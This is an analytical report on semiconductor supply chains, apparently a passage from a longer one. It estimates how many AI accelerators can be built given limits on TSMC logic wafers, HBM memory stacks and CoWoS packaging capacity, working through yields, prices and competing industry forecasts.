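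TSMC's revenue and reported capacity provide another check on wafer prices. Its total revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $40.20 billion, and the 3-nanometre node brought in 30 percent of wafer revenue, according to StorageNewsletter's *TSMC* (2026). If wafer revenue was still about seven-eighths of the total, as in late 2025, the node earned roughly $10.6 billion. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts 3-nanometre capacity that quarter at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. Assuming full production for all three months, the price was about $20,100 to $22,000 per wafer, in line with the prices that Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis's figures imply for 2025.

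The price increase that TechNode expected in the second half of 2026 makes the method less reliable. TSMC's total revenue rose to $46.72 billion in the third quarter, as Park reported, and the 3-nanometre share rose to 33 percent. On the same assumption about wafer revenue, the node's revenue grew by 28 percent in three months. An analyst who kept the price at $20,000 would conclude that TSMC had shipped 28 percent more 3-nanometre wafers. If the whole 15 percent price increase had already taken effect, shipments would have grown by only 11 percent.

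### A ceiling ten times too high

Even an exact wafer count would have been little help in estimating accelerator production in 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.2 million wafers for the 5-nanometre family, which includes the process Nvidia uses for Blackwell. Each wafer holds about 60 dies at the reticle limit, and a B300 needs two dies. If every wafer had gone to Nvidia and every die had worked, TSMC could have supplied the logic for about 65 million B300s. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales and unsold stock imply that Nvidia built fewer than six million accelerators of all kinds that year.

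The four American designers together used about a tenth of advanced logic supply in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's share at 7.4 percent. Changing the yield assumptions cannot account for the rest of the supply.

Without TSMC's confidential allocations, an analyst can narrow the gap by subtracting the wafers other customers used. Apple is the obvious candidate, since Epoch AI thinks it probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than all four accelerator designers combined. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Apple spent $24 billion at TSMC in 2025, about 20 percent of TSMC's revenue. At $20,000 each, that would buy 1.2 million wafers, almost all of TSMC's 3-nanometre output. But Apple also buys chips on other nodes, and its spending may include packaging. To keep the result an upper bound, the analyst can subtract only the smallest number of 3-nanometre wafers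 Apple could have used, and that number can't be worked out from the spending figure.

Estimates for SMIC have the same weakness. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives what it calls a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline scenario, Huawei's Ascend accelerators need at most 20,000 wafers a month. If SMIC devoted all 60,000 monthly wafers in 2026 to 400-square-millimetre dies, like those in the Ascend 950, and only 20 percent of the dies worked, a year's production would still supply about ten million two-die accelerators. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends.

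Morgan Stanley's forecast is much lower because it covers only wafers for AI chips. The bank expects SMIC to make at most 18,000 of these a month by 2027. With the same dies and yield, that would be enough for about three million accelerators a year. The difference from the full-capacity figure comes entirely from the assumed share of wafers that goes to AI chips, so an analyst who uses the 18,000 figure is relying on the bank's judgement about SMIC's customers as well as its factories.

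### The 3-nanometre shortage of 2026

Logic became much scarcer in 2026, as Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 joined Google's latest chips on TSMC's 3-nanometre node. TSMC's C. C. Wei said in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The shortage persisted into September, when supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity while Amazon was gaining a larger share of the 3-nanometre node (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

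*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a March 2026 SemiAnalysis study by Chiam, Xie and Wang, estimates that AI will take just under 60 percent of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. A ceiling based on the node's entire output would then be about 1.7 times AI's actual use in 2026 and less than 1.2 times in 2027, a much smaller gap than the tenfold one of 2025. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI counts only accelerators, across both the 3- and 5-nanometre nodes, while the SemiAnalysis study counts all AI-related chips on the 3-nanometre node, including central processors and network switches.

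The tighter ceiling helps in estimating the AI industry's total output, but much less in estimating a single company's. Capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month is about two million a year, and AI's share would be about 1.2 million. If all of those were used for Rubin, whose two compute dies are also close to the reticle limit, they would hold enough dies for about 36 million accelerators. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million accelerators of all types in 2026. Many of those will be Blackwells, which the 3-nanometre shortage does not limit because TSMC makes them on the older node. Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026.

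An upper bound should allow for factories exceeding their reported capacity. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines at more than 100 percent of their effective capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some process steps to other factories. A shortage of wafers also does not prove that wafers are the binding input. Broadcom, which helps Google make its accelerators, needed more wafers from TSMC in December 2026, but it also faced limits on packaging, optical components and circuit boards, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

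The number of accelerators each wafer yields is also uncertain. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone chips will use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, and that giving a quarter of those to AI would allow TSMC to make about 700,000 more Rubins. That is only about six per wafer, although a wafer has room for about 30 pairs of compute dies. If the wafers held only compute dies, the yield would have to be about 21 percent. More likely, Chiam and colleagues also set aside wafers for the central processors and switches that accompany each Rubin, which use the same node. Six per wafer may be reasonable for a best estimate, but an upper bound on Rubin production would have to use 30.

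## From memory wafers to HBM stacks to accelerators

HBM supply gives a much tighter upper bound on accelerator production than logic wafer supply does, because almost all HBM goes into AI accelerators. To find M, the number of working stacks in the earlier formula, analysts must guess yields if they start from memory wafers, or prices if they start from memory makers' revenue.

### Building a stack

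A memory maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer, etches vertical channels through each die and fills the channels with metal to carry signals between layers. It then thins the wafer, tests the dies and bonds eight or twelve good ones into a stack. The base die at the bottom connects the stack to the rest of the package. In HBM3E, which the B300 uses, the base die only passes signals through. HBM4, which Rubin uses, has 2,048 data connections instead of 1,024, and SK Hynix and Samsung are working with foundries (contract chipmakers) to give it a logic base die, according to I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*. An HBM4 stack therefore needs a foundry-made die as well as its memory dies.

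One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of L layers succeeds with probability q, and failures are independent, the share of stacks that work is q^L:

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |

Memory makers need to test dies before stacking them. If a maker stacked untested dies, of which 70 percent worked, only 1.4 percent of its 12-layer stacks would be free of bad dies. But testing can't prevent bonding faults, and a failed stack wastes the good dies in it. At 99 percent bonding success per layer, the maker uses 13.5 good dies for every working 12-layer stack, and at 98 percent it uses 15.3.

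SK Hynix said in October 2026 that its HBM4 yield had beaten its plan and that it had raised its target, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company distinguished its fab yield, for making the dies, from its back-end yield, for stacking and packaging them. An estimate needs both figures, and neither can be inferred from the fact that yield beat the plan.

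### From wafers to accelerators

If W is the number of DRAM wafers, n the dies on each and Y the die yield, the number of working stacks is

M = W × n × Y × q^L / L

The following example converts 100,000 wafers a month into B300s. The wafer count and all the yields are invented. The die size comes from Epoch AI, which allows 11 by 11 millimetres for a stack.

| Assumption | Monthly result |
|---|---|
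| 500 dies per wafer (121 mm² each, 3 mm unusable edge) | 50 million dies |
| 70% die yield | 35 million working dies |
| 12 dies per stack | 2.92 million stacks begun |
| 99% success per layer | 2.59 million working stacks |
| 8 stacks per accelerator | memory for 323,000 B300s |
| 95% of packages survive | 307,000 finished B300s |

If the success rate per layer were 98 percent, output would fall to 272,000. If every yield were 100 percent, output would reach its upper bound of about 520,000. Even then, a memory wafer would hold enough memory for only five B300s, while a logic wafer with perfect yield has enough compute dies for 30.

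W is the hardest number to find because the factories that make HBM also make ordinary DRAM. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, citing TrendForce's research, reports that memory makers can move production to ordinary DRAM if buyers refuse their HBM prices. An upper bound based on wafers would have to include every DRAM line that a maker could convert to HBM in time.

### Wafers, stacks, gigabytes and dollars

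The choice of unit can change how large HBM production looks. It made up only about 20 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM shipments in October 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). But HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, the standard memory in new computers, as Ke (2026), in *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs*, notes. If the 20 percent refers to bits, HBM took up about 43 percent of the company's DRAM wafers:

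(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.43

Stacks are the easiest unit to convert into accelerators, since a package has a fixed number of places for them. However, a stack may have eight or twelve layers, so the same number of stacks can require very different numbers of wafers. Gigabytes account for the number of layers, but an analyst then needs to know how much memory each accelerator has. Dollars are the furthest removed from physical production, but companies and market researchers publish more figures in dollars than in any other unit.

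Epoch AI estimates the HBM market in dollars by dividing a supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. Some of the revenue figures come from Micron, which said its HBM revenue exceeded $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025, grew by nearly half in the third and reached nearly $2 billion in the fourth. Revenue of $2 billion implies a market of $10 billion if Micron's share was 20 percent, or $8 billion if it was 25 percent.

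To limit such errors, Epoch AI checks its quarterly figures against Micron's estimates of the whole market, which are $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which it trusts less than the annual totals, rise from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025.

Figures for 2026 show how badly the quarterly method can go wrong. The brokerage Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung, up 33 percent from the second quarter, and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, up 11 percent, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. These estimates imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK Hynix. The research firm Counterpoint put their market shares that quarter at 33 and 50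 percent. Dividing revenue by market share gives a total market of about $20 billion using Samsung's figures but about $14 billion using SK Hynix's, so at least one of the revenue or share figures must be well off.

Relying on old revenue ratios is also risky. HBM made up 40 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue at the end of 2024. Bernstein's estimate of HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 is only about a tenth of the company's total revenue, which also includes flash memory. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that total revenue had more than quadrupled in a year. Ordinary memory had also become much more expensive.

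### How the price changes the ceiling

To convert a market value V into a maximum number of accelerators, an analyst divides it by the price per gigabyte p and the gigabytes per accelerator g. With y again the share of packages that survive,

N ≤ y × V / (p × g)

Epoch AI uses $12 to $15 per gigabyte for HBM2E, an older generation. Applying those prices to the whole $35 billion market of 2025, and assuming that every package survives, gives these ceilings if all the memory went to a single product:

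| Accelerator | Memory | Ceiling at $12 per GB | Ceiling at $15 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 36 million | 29 million |
| H200 | 141 GB | 21 million | 17 million |
| B200 | 192 GB | 15 million | 12 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | 10 million | 8 million |

These prices are only illustrative, since the newer chips use newer memory. In the table, a price 25 percent too high lowers the ceiling by a fifth, so an upper bound should use the lowest plausible price. Even at $12, the ceiling of 10 million B300s is far below the 65 million that TSMC's 5-nanometre wafers would have allowed.

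HBM prices also change over time and between contracts. When Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 supply in May 2025, buyers had more bargaining power and early HBM3E prices were well below those of 2025, according to TrendForce research in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. A memory shortage and larger orders for AI chips then pushed prices up. TrendForce expected HBM4 to carry a premium of more than 30 percent. If a 30 percent premium applies per gigabyte, a billion dollars buys about 23 percent less HBM4 than HBM3E, and an analyst who used the HBM3E price for both would overestimate the number of accelerators.

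### How tight the ceiling became

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 66 percent of the world's HBM supply in 2024 and about 90 percent in 2025, reaching 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025. By contrast, they used about a tenth of the supply of advanced logic.

Nvidia's share of HBM spending rose from 46 to 69 percent in 2025. Its spending nearly tripled, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the market doubled. The share rose mostly because Nvidia moved to accelerators with more memory and because US export controls took Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled HBM in 2024, largely out of the market.

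TrendForce's 2025 estimate for Nvidia is similar, at 68 percent, but its estimates for the other three designers are higher. Its four estimates add up to 95 percent, compared with Epoch AI's 90. That 5-point difference is as large as the share TrendForce leaves for everyone else.

The 97 percent figure also depends on an assumed price per gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates supply from revenue, but it estimates use by multiplying the number of accelerators by the memory in each and by that price. If the real price was 10 percent lower than assumed, the designers used 87 percent of supply that quarter.

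The figure also includes HBM that Nvidia had bought but not yet packaged into accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Nvidia's accelerator-related raw materials were HBM and that Nvidia bought 70 percent of this stock in the last quarter. On those assumptions, the memory was worth about $1 billion, or 9 percent of the quarter's supply.

Such timing affects annual totals less. Epoch AI gives a chance of around 5 percent that its estimate of the four designers' HBM use in 2025 exceeds its estimate of supply.

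### Fewer layers, more accelerators

A ceiling based on HBM assumes a certain amount of memory per accelerator, but designers can change that amount when memory is scarce. In August 2026, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix to make more of the HBM4 for its Rubin generation in 8-layer stacks (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). A Rubin with eight 12-layer stacks has 288 gigabytes of memory, or 3 gigabytes per die. With eight 8-layer stacks of the same dies, it would have 192 gigabytes.

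The same dies make 50 percent more 8-layer stacks than 12-layer ones. The shorter stacks also fail less often, so at 99 percent success per layer the maker gets 56 percent more working stacks. If memory limits production, Nvidia could build 56 percent more Rubins from the same memory wafers.

SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that customers were deliberately choosing stacks with fewer layers, to get more stacks out of the same total capacity and so build more accelerators (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). It added that customers moving from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E, the next generation, would lose less memory than the drop in layers suggests, because each HBM4E die holds more.

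Rubin Ultra's memory could change even more. Nvidia showed the accelerator with 1 terabyte of HBM4E, but has reportedly tested versions with 192 or 256 gigabytes and with fewer than the announced 16 stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Eight stacks of eight dies would provide 192 gigabytes with 3-gigabyte dies, or 256 gigabytes with 4-gigabyte dies. The same total supply of gigabytes would then equip four or five times as many accelerators as under the original design.

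In August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) listed four options for Rubin Ultra, combining 8 or 12 layers with HBM4 or HBM4E, and said Nvidia had not decided. By September, Nvidia was reportedly moving towards eight layers (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). TrendForce gives a different motive from SK Hynix's, saying that Nvidia's priority for Rubin Ultra is faster memory connections, followed by a larger number of GPUs.

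Forecasts of memory supply have become poor guides to the number of accelerators. TrendForce expects shipments of HBM, measured in bits, to grow by 50 to 60 percent in 2027. If memory per accelerator stays the same, that is enough for 50 to 60 percent more accelerators. If every accelerator went from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks of the same dies, it would be enough for 125 to 140 percent more. If every accelerator went from 288 gigabytes to a full terabyte, production would have to fall by more than half, even with that growth.

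### HBM4 supply in late 2026

Before a memory maker can sell a new kind of HBM in volume, the customer must test and approve it, a process called qualification. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it was ready to mass-produce HBM4 and would begin shipping it that quarter, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). But Nvidia had raised the required speed to more than 11 gigabits per second for each connection, so all three suppliers had to revise their designs. TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26* (2026) expected mass production no earlier than the end of March 2026, partly because strong demand for Blackwell had also led Nvidia to adjust Rubin's schedule.

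Samsung began volume shipments in February 2026. TrendForce reported in June that signal problems had delayed SK Hynix's qualification and pushed its full-scale production into the third quarter. In the meantime, SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM. Treating all of its HBM capacity as output in the first half of 2026 would therefore count stacks it never made. SK Hynix says its 12-layer HBM4 is shipping on the schedule it agreed with customers, which is consistent with a delay if they had revised that schedule.

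HBM4 is now replacing HBM3E. Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled in the third quarter, reaching 60 percent of its HBM revenue, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. SK Hynix expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter. Nvidia has lowered the memory bandwidth it advertises for Rubin systems, according to Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. If Nvidia now accepts slower stacks, more of each supplier's output will qualify.

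Demand for HBM is well above supply. Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027. SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. But its long-term agreements with 14 customers cover only a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and its "sold out" claim includes orders it is still negotiating. In May 2026, Epoch AI described Micron as effectively sold out too.

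Such statements make it unlikely that HBM lines are idle, so capacity becomes a better guide to output, but they don't give the size of that output.

New factories will add supply slowly. SK Hynix expects its M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and it plans a large increase in capital spending in 2027, partly for the first plant at its new Yongin site. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) reports that the company aims to double its memory capacity in five years. That is about 15 percent a year, far less than the 50 to 60 percent growth that TrendForce expects for HBM across the industry in 2027. If the other makers expand at a similar pace, most of HBM's growth will have to come from denser dies, better yields and wafers taken from ordinary DRAM.

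More wafers may not bring a proportional increase in stacks, either. Samsung plans to begin mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027, but says that HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, have larger dies and need more wiring steps. In the worked example above, making the dies 10 percent larger would reduce the number per wafer from about 500 to about 450, before any loss of yield.

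## Packaging capacity at TSMC and elsewhere

Packaging is the last of the three inputs. Analysts quote its capacity in wafers a month, meaning wafers of interposers rather than wafers of compute dies. They convert it into accelerators with the formula

accelerators = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

For example, 1,000 packaging wafers become 15,200 accelerators if each wafer holds 16 packages and the yield is 95 percent. An analyst can work out the number of packages per wafer from the size of the parts. The number of wafers is much less certain, because estimates of it come mostly from unnamed suppliers.

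### Silicon interposers and silicon bridges

CoWoS-S, the original of several CoWoS variants, uses a silicon interposer. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how TSMC makes these packages. The company etches holes partway through a blank wafer, fills them with copper and lays wiring on top. In the chip-on-wafer step, it places tested compute dies and HBM stacks on this wafer, melts the solder under them in an oven, and adds resin to fill the gaps and cover the top. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the interposer is about a tenth of a millimetre thick, exposing the copper. In the wafer-on-substrate step, it adds solder bumps to the back, saws the wafer into pieces and mounts each on a substrate.

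Interposers for accelerators are larger than the reticle limit, so TSMC prints them in several exposures and stitches the patterns together. But larger pieces of thin silicon crack more easily. In *AI Capacity Constraints*, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) thought that the interposer in AMD's MI300, at 3.5 times the reticle limit, might be close to the maximum size for one piece of silicon.

CoWoS-L avoids this problem by embedding small silicon bridges in an organic layer, putting the densest wiring only where neighbouring dies need it. In 2023 TSMC was aiming for CoWoS-L interposers six times the reticle limit (Shilov, *TSMC Preps 6x Reticle Size Super Carrier Interposer for Extreme SiP Processors*, 2023). The H100 uses CoWoS-S, while Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which TechInsights confirmed by examining a B200 taken from a server (*NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging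 Analysis*, 2025). A third variant, CoWoS-R, has no silicon in its interposer and costs less.

A production line for one variant of CoWoS can't always make another. Epoch AI notes that CoWoS-S inventory was reportedly building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained scarce. Because B300s use CoWoS-L, a figure for total CoWoS capacity can overstate how many of them TSMC could package.

### Packages per wafer

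Epoch AI finds how many interposers fit on a wafer by laying out each accelerator's dies and memory stacks and estimating the size of the rectangle they need. The same method works for the H100 and B300, with a few assumptions about shape.

The H100's 814-square-millimetre die measures about 26 by 31 millimetres if it fills the width of the lithography field. Each side of the die has three memory positions, each 11 millimetres square. Five of the six positions hold HBM stacks, and the sixth holds a dummy piece of silicon for support. Together, the die and the memory positions cover a rectangle of 48 by 33 millimetres, or 50 by 35 with a millimetre of margin on each side.

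The B300 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, which together form a block of about 31 by 52 millimetres. A column of four HBM stacks on either side widens the block from 31 to 53 millimetres, and the margins bring the interposer to 55 by 54 millimetres.

| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer area | 1,750 mm² | 2,970 mm² |
| Multiple of the reticle limit | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Interposers in each row of the wafer | 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 4, 4, 2 |
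| Packages per wafer | 28 | 16 |

The B300 result matches the wafer in Nvidia's video. Removing the margins would raise the H100's count to 31 but leave the B300's at 16.

The approximation for dies per wafer from the section on logic wafers overestimates edge losses for pieces this large, so it is better to draw the grid. With the same areas and a 3-millimetre unusable edge, the approximation gives only 23 H100s and 11 B300s.

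Published figures can be even further off. TweakTown's *NVIDIA still hasn't signed with Samsung HBM* repeats a claim from TheElec, a Korean trade publication, that the H100's interposer is 3.3 times the size of a lithography mask and that a wafer yields only nine. An interposer of that size would be slightly smaller than the B300's, and Nvidia fits 16 of those on a wafer. An analyst who used nine would estimate about a third as many H100s as the layout above allows.

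Larger packages will further reduce the number that fit on a wafer. TSMC was making interposers of 5.5 times the reticle limit in 2026 and plans to reach 14 times in 2028, according to *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If the interposers are square, a wafer holds nine at the 2026 size but only two at the 2028 size. An analyst can therefore infer little about growth in accelerators from growth in wafers without also knowing which products the wafers will carry.

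### Packaging yield

Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95 to 99 percent for CoWoS-S packages and a lower yield for CoWoS-L, which is newer and more complex and had an early fault with Blackwell. TSMC's own figures are higher. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported yields above 98 percent in May 2026, and 华尔街见闻 gives the same figure for the 5.5-reticle size.

A failed package takes its contents with it. By the time a final test finds the fault, solder and hardened resin hold the dies and memory stacks in place, and the manufacturer discards them all. For a B300 this means two good compute dies and eight good HBM stacks. Epoch AI therefore divides by packaging yield when it calculates each input, as in its formula for logic:

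logic wafers = accelerators / (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

At a packaging yield of 95 percent, producing accelerators takes 5.3 percent more of each input than the finished units contain. Epoch AI estimates that the four large American designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS in 2025, $7.0 billion on logic and $31.5 billion on HBM. On average, a failed package therefore wastes more than four dollars of logic dies and HBM for each dollar of packaging.

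Packages with more parts have more chances to fail. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) models a GPU built from many small dies and puts its assembly yield at 88.6 percent. Doubling the number of parts lowers the yield to 78.6 percent. Both yields are consistent with a 99 percent chance of success for each part, with 12 parts in the smaller package and 24 in the larger. At that rate, a B300, with ten parts, would have a yield of 90 percent. For the B300 to reach 98 percent, each part would have to succeed 99.8 percent of the time.

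In the same study's separate model of the interposer, yield falls from about 65 to 43.5 percent as the area doubles to about seven times the reticle limit. If the manufacturer finds a bad interposer before placing any dies on it, only the interposer is lost. TSMC's 98 percent and the study's much lower figures may therefore describe different things. A forecast that leaves out interposer losses will overestimate the number of packages from each wafer.

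### From exit rates to a year's capacity

Most public capacity figures are exit rates, the monthly capacity at the end of a year. Epoch AI takes many of its figures from a list by Nenni, in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki. To get a year's capacity, it draws a straight line between one year-end and the next and adds up the months. If C₀ and C₁ are the monthly rates at the start and end of the year, this comes to about

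annual capacity = 12 × (C₀ + C₁) / 2

Using the midpoint of each reported range gives:

| Year | Wafers a month at year-end | Capacity for the year | Exit rate × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 312,000 | 450,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 645,000 | 840,000 |

Treating the year-end rate as the year's average overstates capacity by 44 percent in 2024 and 30 percent in 2025. For 2025, it gives 840,000 wafers, enough for 13.4 million B300s, instead of 645,000 wafers, enough for 10.3 million. The 10.3 million is close to the 8 to 10 million that the year's HBM would have allowed at the illustrative prices used earlier.

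Epoch AI's other results provide a consistency check. It estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 58.5 percent of supply, which implies a total supply of 644,000. The fit is worse for 2024, when Nvidia's 187,000 wafers and 53.4 percent share imply a total supply of 350,000, more than the 336,000 obtained from the high ends of the reported ranges.

A straight line is only a guess about when the equipment started work. TSMC could have processed 840,000 wafers in 2025 if it had added all of that year's new capacity in January, but only 450,000 if it had added it at the end of December. Multiplying the exit rate by 12 is therefore a poor best estimate, but it gives a valid upper bound if capacity only grew during the year and the exit rate itself is not an underestimate.

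### How the forecasts rose

In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a forecast of 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. Nenni's list gave 90,000 to 110,000. The trade publication DIGITIMES at one point projected 88,000, partly because it expected growth in Nvidia's shipments to slow.

A year later the expected figure was much higher. TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025) put capacity at 75,000 to 80,000 in December 2025 and reported that TSMC was aiming for up to 120,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026. In March 2026 Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, gave TSMC's raised target as 125,000. By July, equipment makers said an original plan for 110,000 had grown to more than 130,000, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). An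 analyst who had used the 2024 forecast would have underestimated year-end capacity by about 30 percent.

Forecasts for 2027 are further apart. The equipment makers put TSMC's target at about 200,000 wafers a month but considered that the low end, and optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of the year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), summarising a Taiwanese report from September, gives 260,000 by 2028. 华尔街见闻 gives 170,000 for 2027 but notes that some plans show 200,000 by the end of that year.

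Some forecasts give annual totals, which are easy to mistake for the year-end monthly rate multiplied by 12. Investors cited by TrendForce expected TSMC's capacity to be about 1.3 million units in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. If the units are wafers, these totals fit the monthly figures. A steady rise from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027 gives 1.98 million for the year, while 12 months at 200,000 would give 2.4 million.

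### Where the figures come from

TSMC said in May 2026 that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, TrendForce reported. Five years of 80 percent growth would multiply capacity by about 19, from 10,000 wafers a month in 2022, a rough figure from 华尔街见闻, to about 189,000 in 2027. That supports the forecasts near 200,000, but the starting figure is also unofficial, and an error of 1,000 in it would change the result by about 19,000.

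The monthly figures come from people who do business with TSMC and talk to Taiwanese journalists. Early in 2026, TSMC gave its suppliers a forecast of the equipment it would need for all of 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026). Journalists also look at the size of new buildings and the progress of construction, but floor space alone is a weak guide to capacity. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that TSMC's new packaging plant in Zhunan had room for perhaps a million wafers a year, for CoWoS and other packaging technologies, but all of TSMC's CoWoS lines together ended that year at no more than 16,000 wafers a month.

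Other outlets then repeat the figures. The 东方财富网 article reposts DIGITIMES's July report by way of a Chinese news agency, AsiaAI.FYI relays the Taiwanese site TechNews, and TrendForce's news pages often summarise Commercial Times or Economic Daily News. Five articles with the same number may thus rely on a single equipment maker. An analyst should trace each figure to its earliest source and count that source once.

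Meeting a capacity target also depends on machines arriving on time. In July 2026 TSMC had not yet divided its 2027 equipment orders among suppliers, and Chen reported lead times of at least seven to nine months. Machines ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would still have to install and qualify them.

CoWoS supply was still short in late 2026. Investors had expected the supply gap to narrow from about 20 percent in June to 10 percent by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). In October TSMC was considering a price increase of up to 20 percent, according to a report that TSMC had not confirmed, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. For 2027, TrendForce (2026) expects the shortage to ease slightly, but one estimate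 in 华尔街见闻 has it widening to about 700,000 wafers, or more than 30 percent.

### Wafers that carry other chips

Epoch AI estimates that the four large American designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity to package accelerators in 2025, so total capacity gave a fairly tight upper limit on accelerator production. The limit is becoming looser because central processors and network switches now use CoWoS too.

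Morgan Stanley expects customers to want 1.384 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2.682 million in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻. UBS forecasts 1.307 million and 2.475 million. Morgan Stanley attributes 780,000 of the 2026 wafers to Nvidia, but some of these will carry Nvidia's Vera central processors and switch chips. It expects AMD's demand to rise from 130,000 wafers to 530,000 in 2027, with Venice server processors accounting for more than half of the increase. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, also reports that Morgan Stanley expects processors to raise AMD's share.

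At 16 packages per wafer and a 95 percent yield, Nvidia's 780,000 wafers would make 11.9 million accelerators, twice the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects for 2026. Larger packages explain part of the difference. If a quarter of the 5.9 million were Rubins, and nine Rubins fitted on a wafer, Nvidia would need about 465,000 wafers to make all 5.9 million. The other 315,000 wafers would have to go to processors, switches and accelerators for sale in 2027, unless the bank's wafer figure is too high or Epoch AI's accelerator figure is too low.

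Such demand figures may not be independent of shipment forecasts. 华尔街见闻 pairs 270,000 wafers with 6.75 million Venice processors, and 180,000 wafers with 3.6 million of a Google accelerator that Taiwan's MediaTek helps design. The ratios are exactly 25 and 20 packages per wafer, which suggests that someone calculated the wafer demand by dividing expected shipments by an assumed number of packages per wafer. If so, converting the wafers back into chips would only recover the original forecast.

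### ASE, SPIL and Amkor

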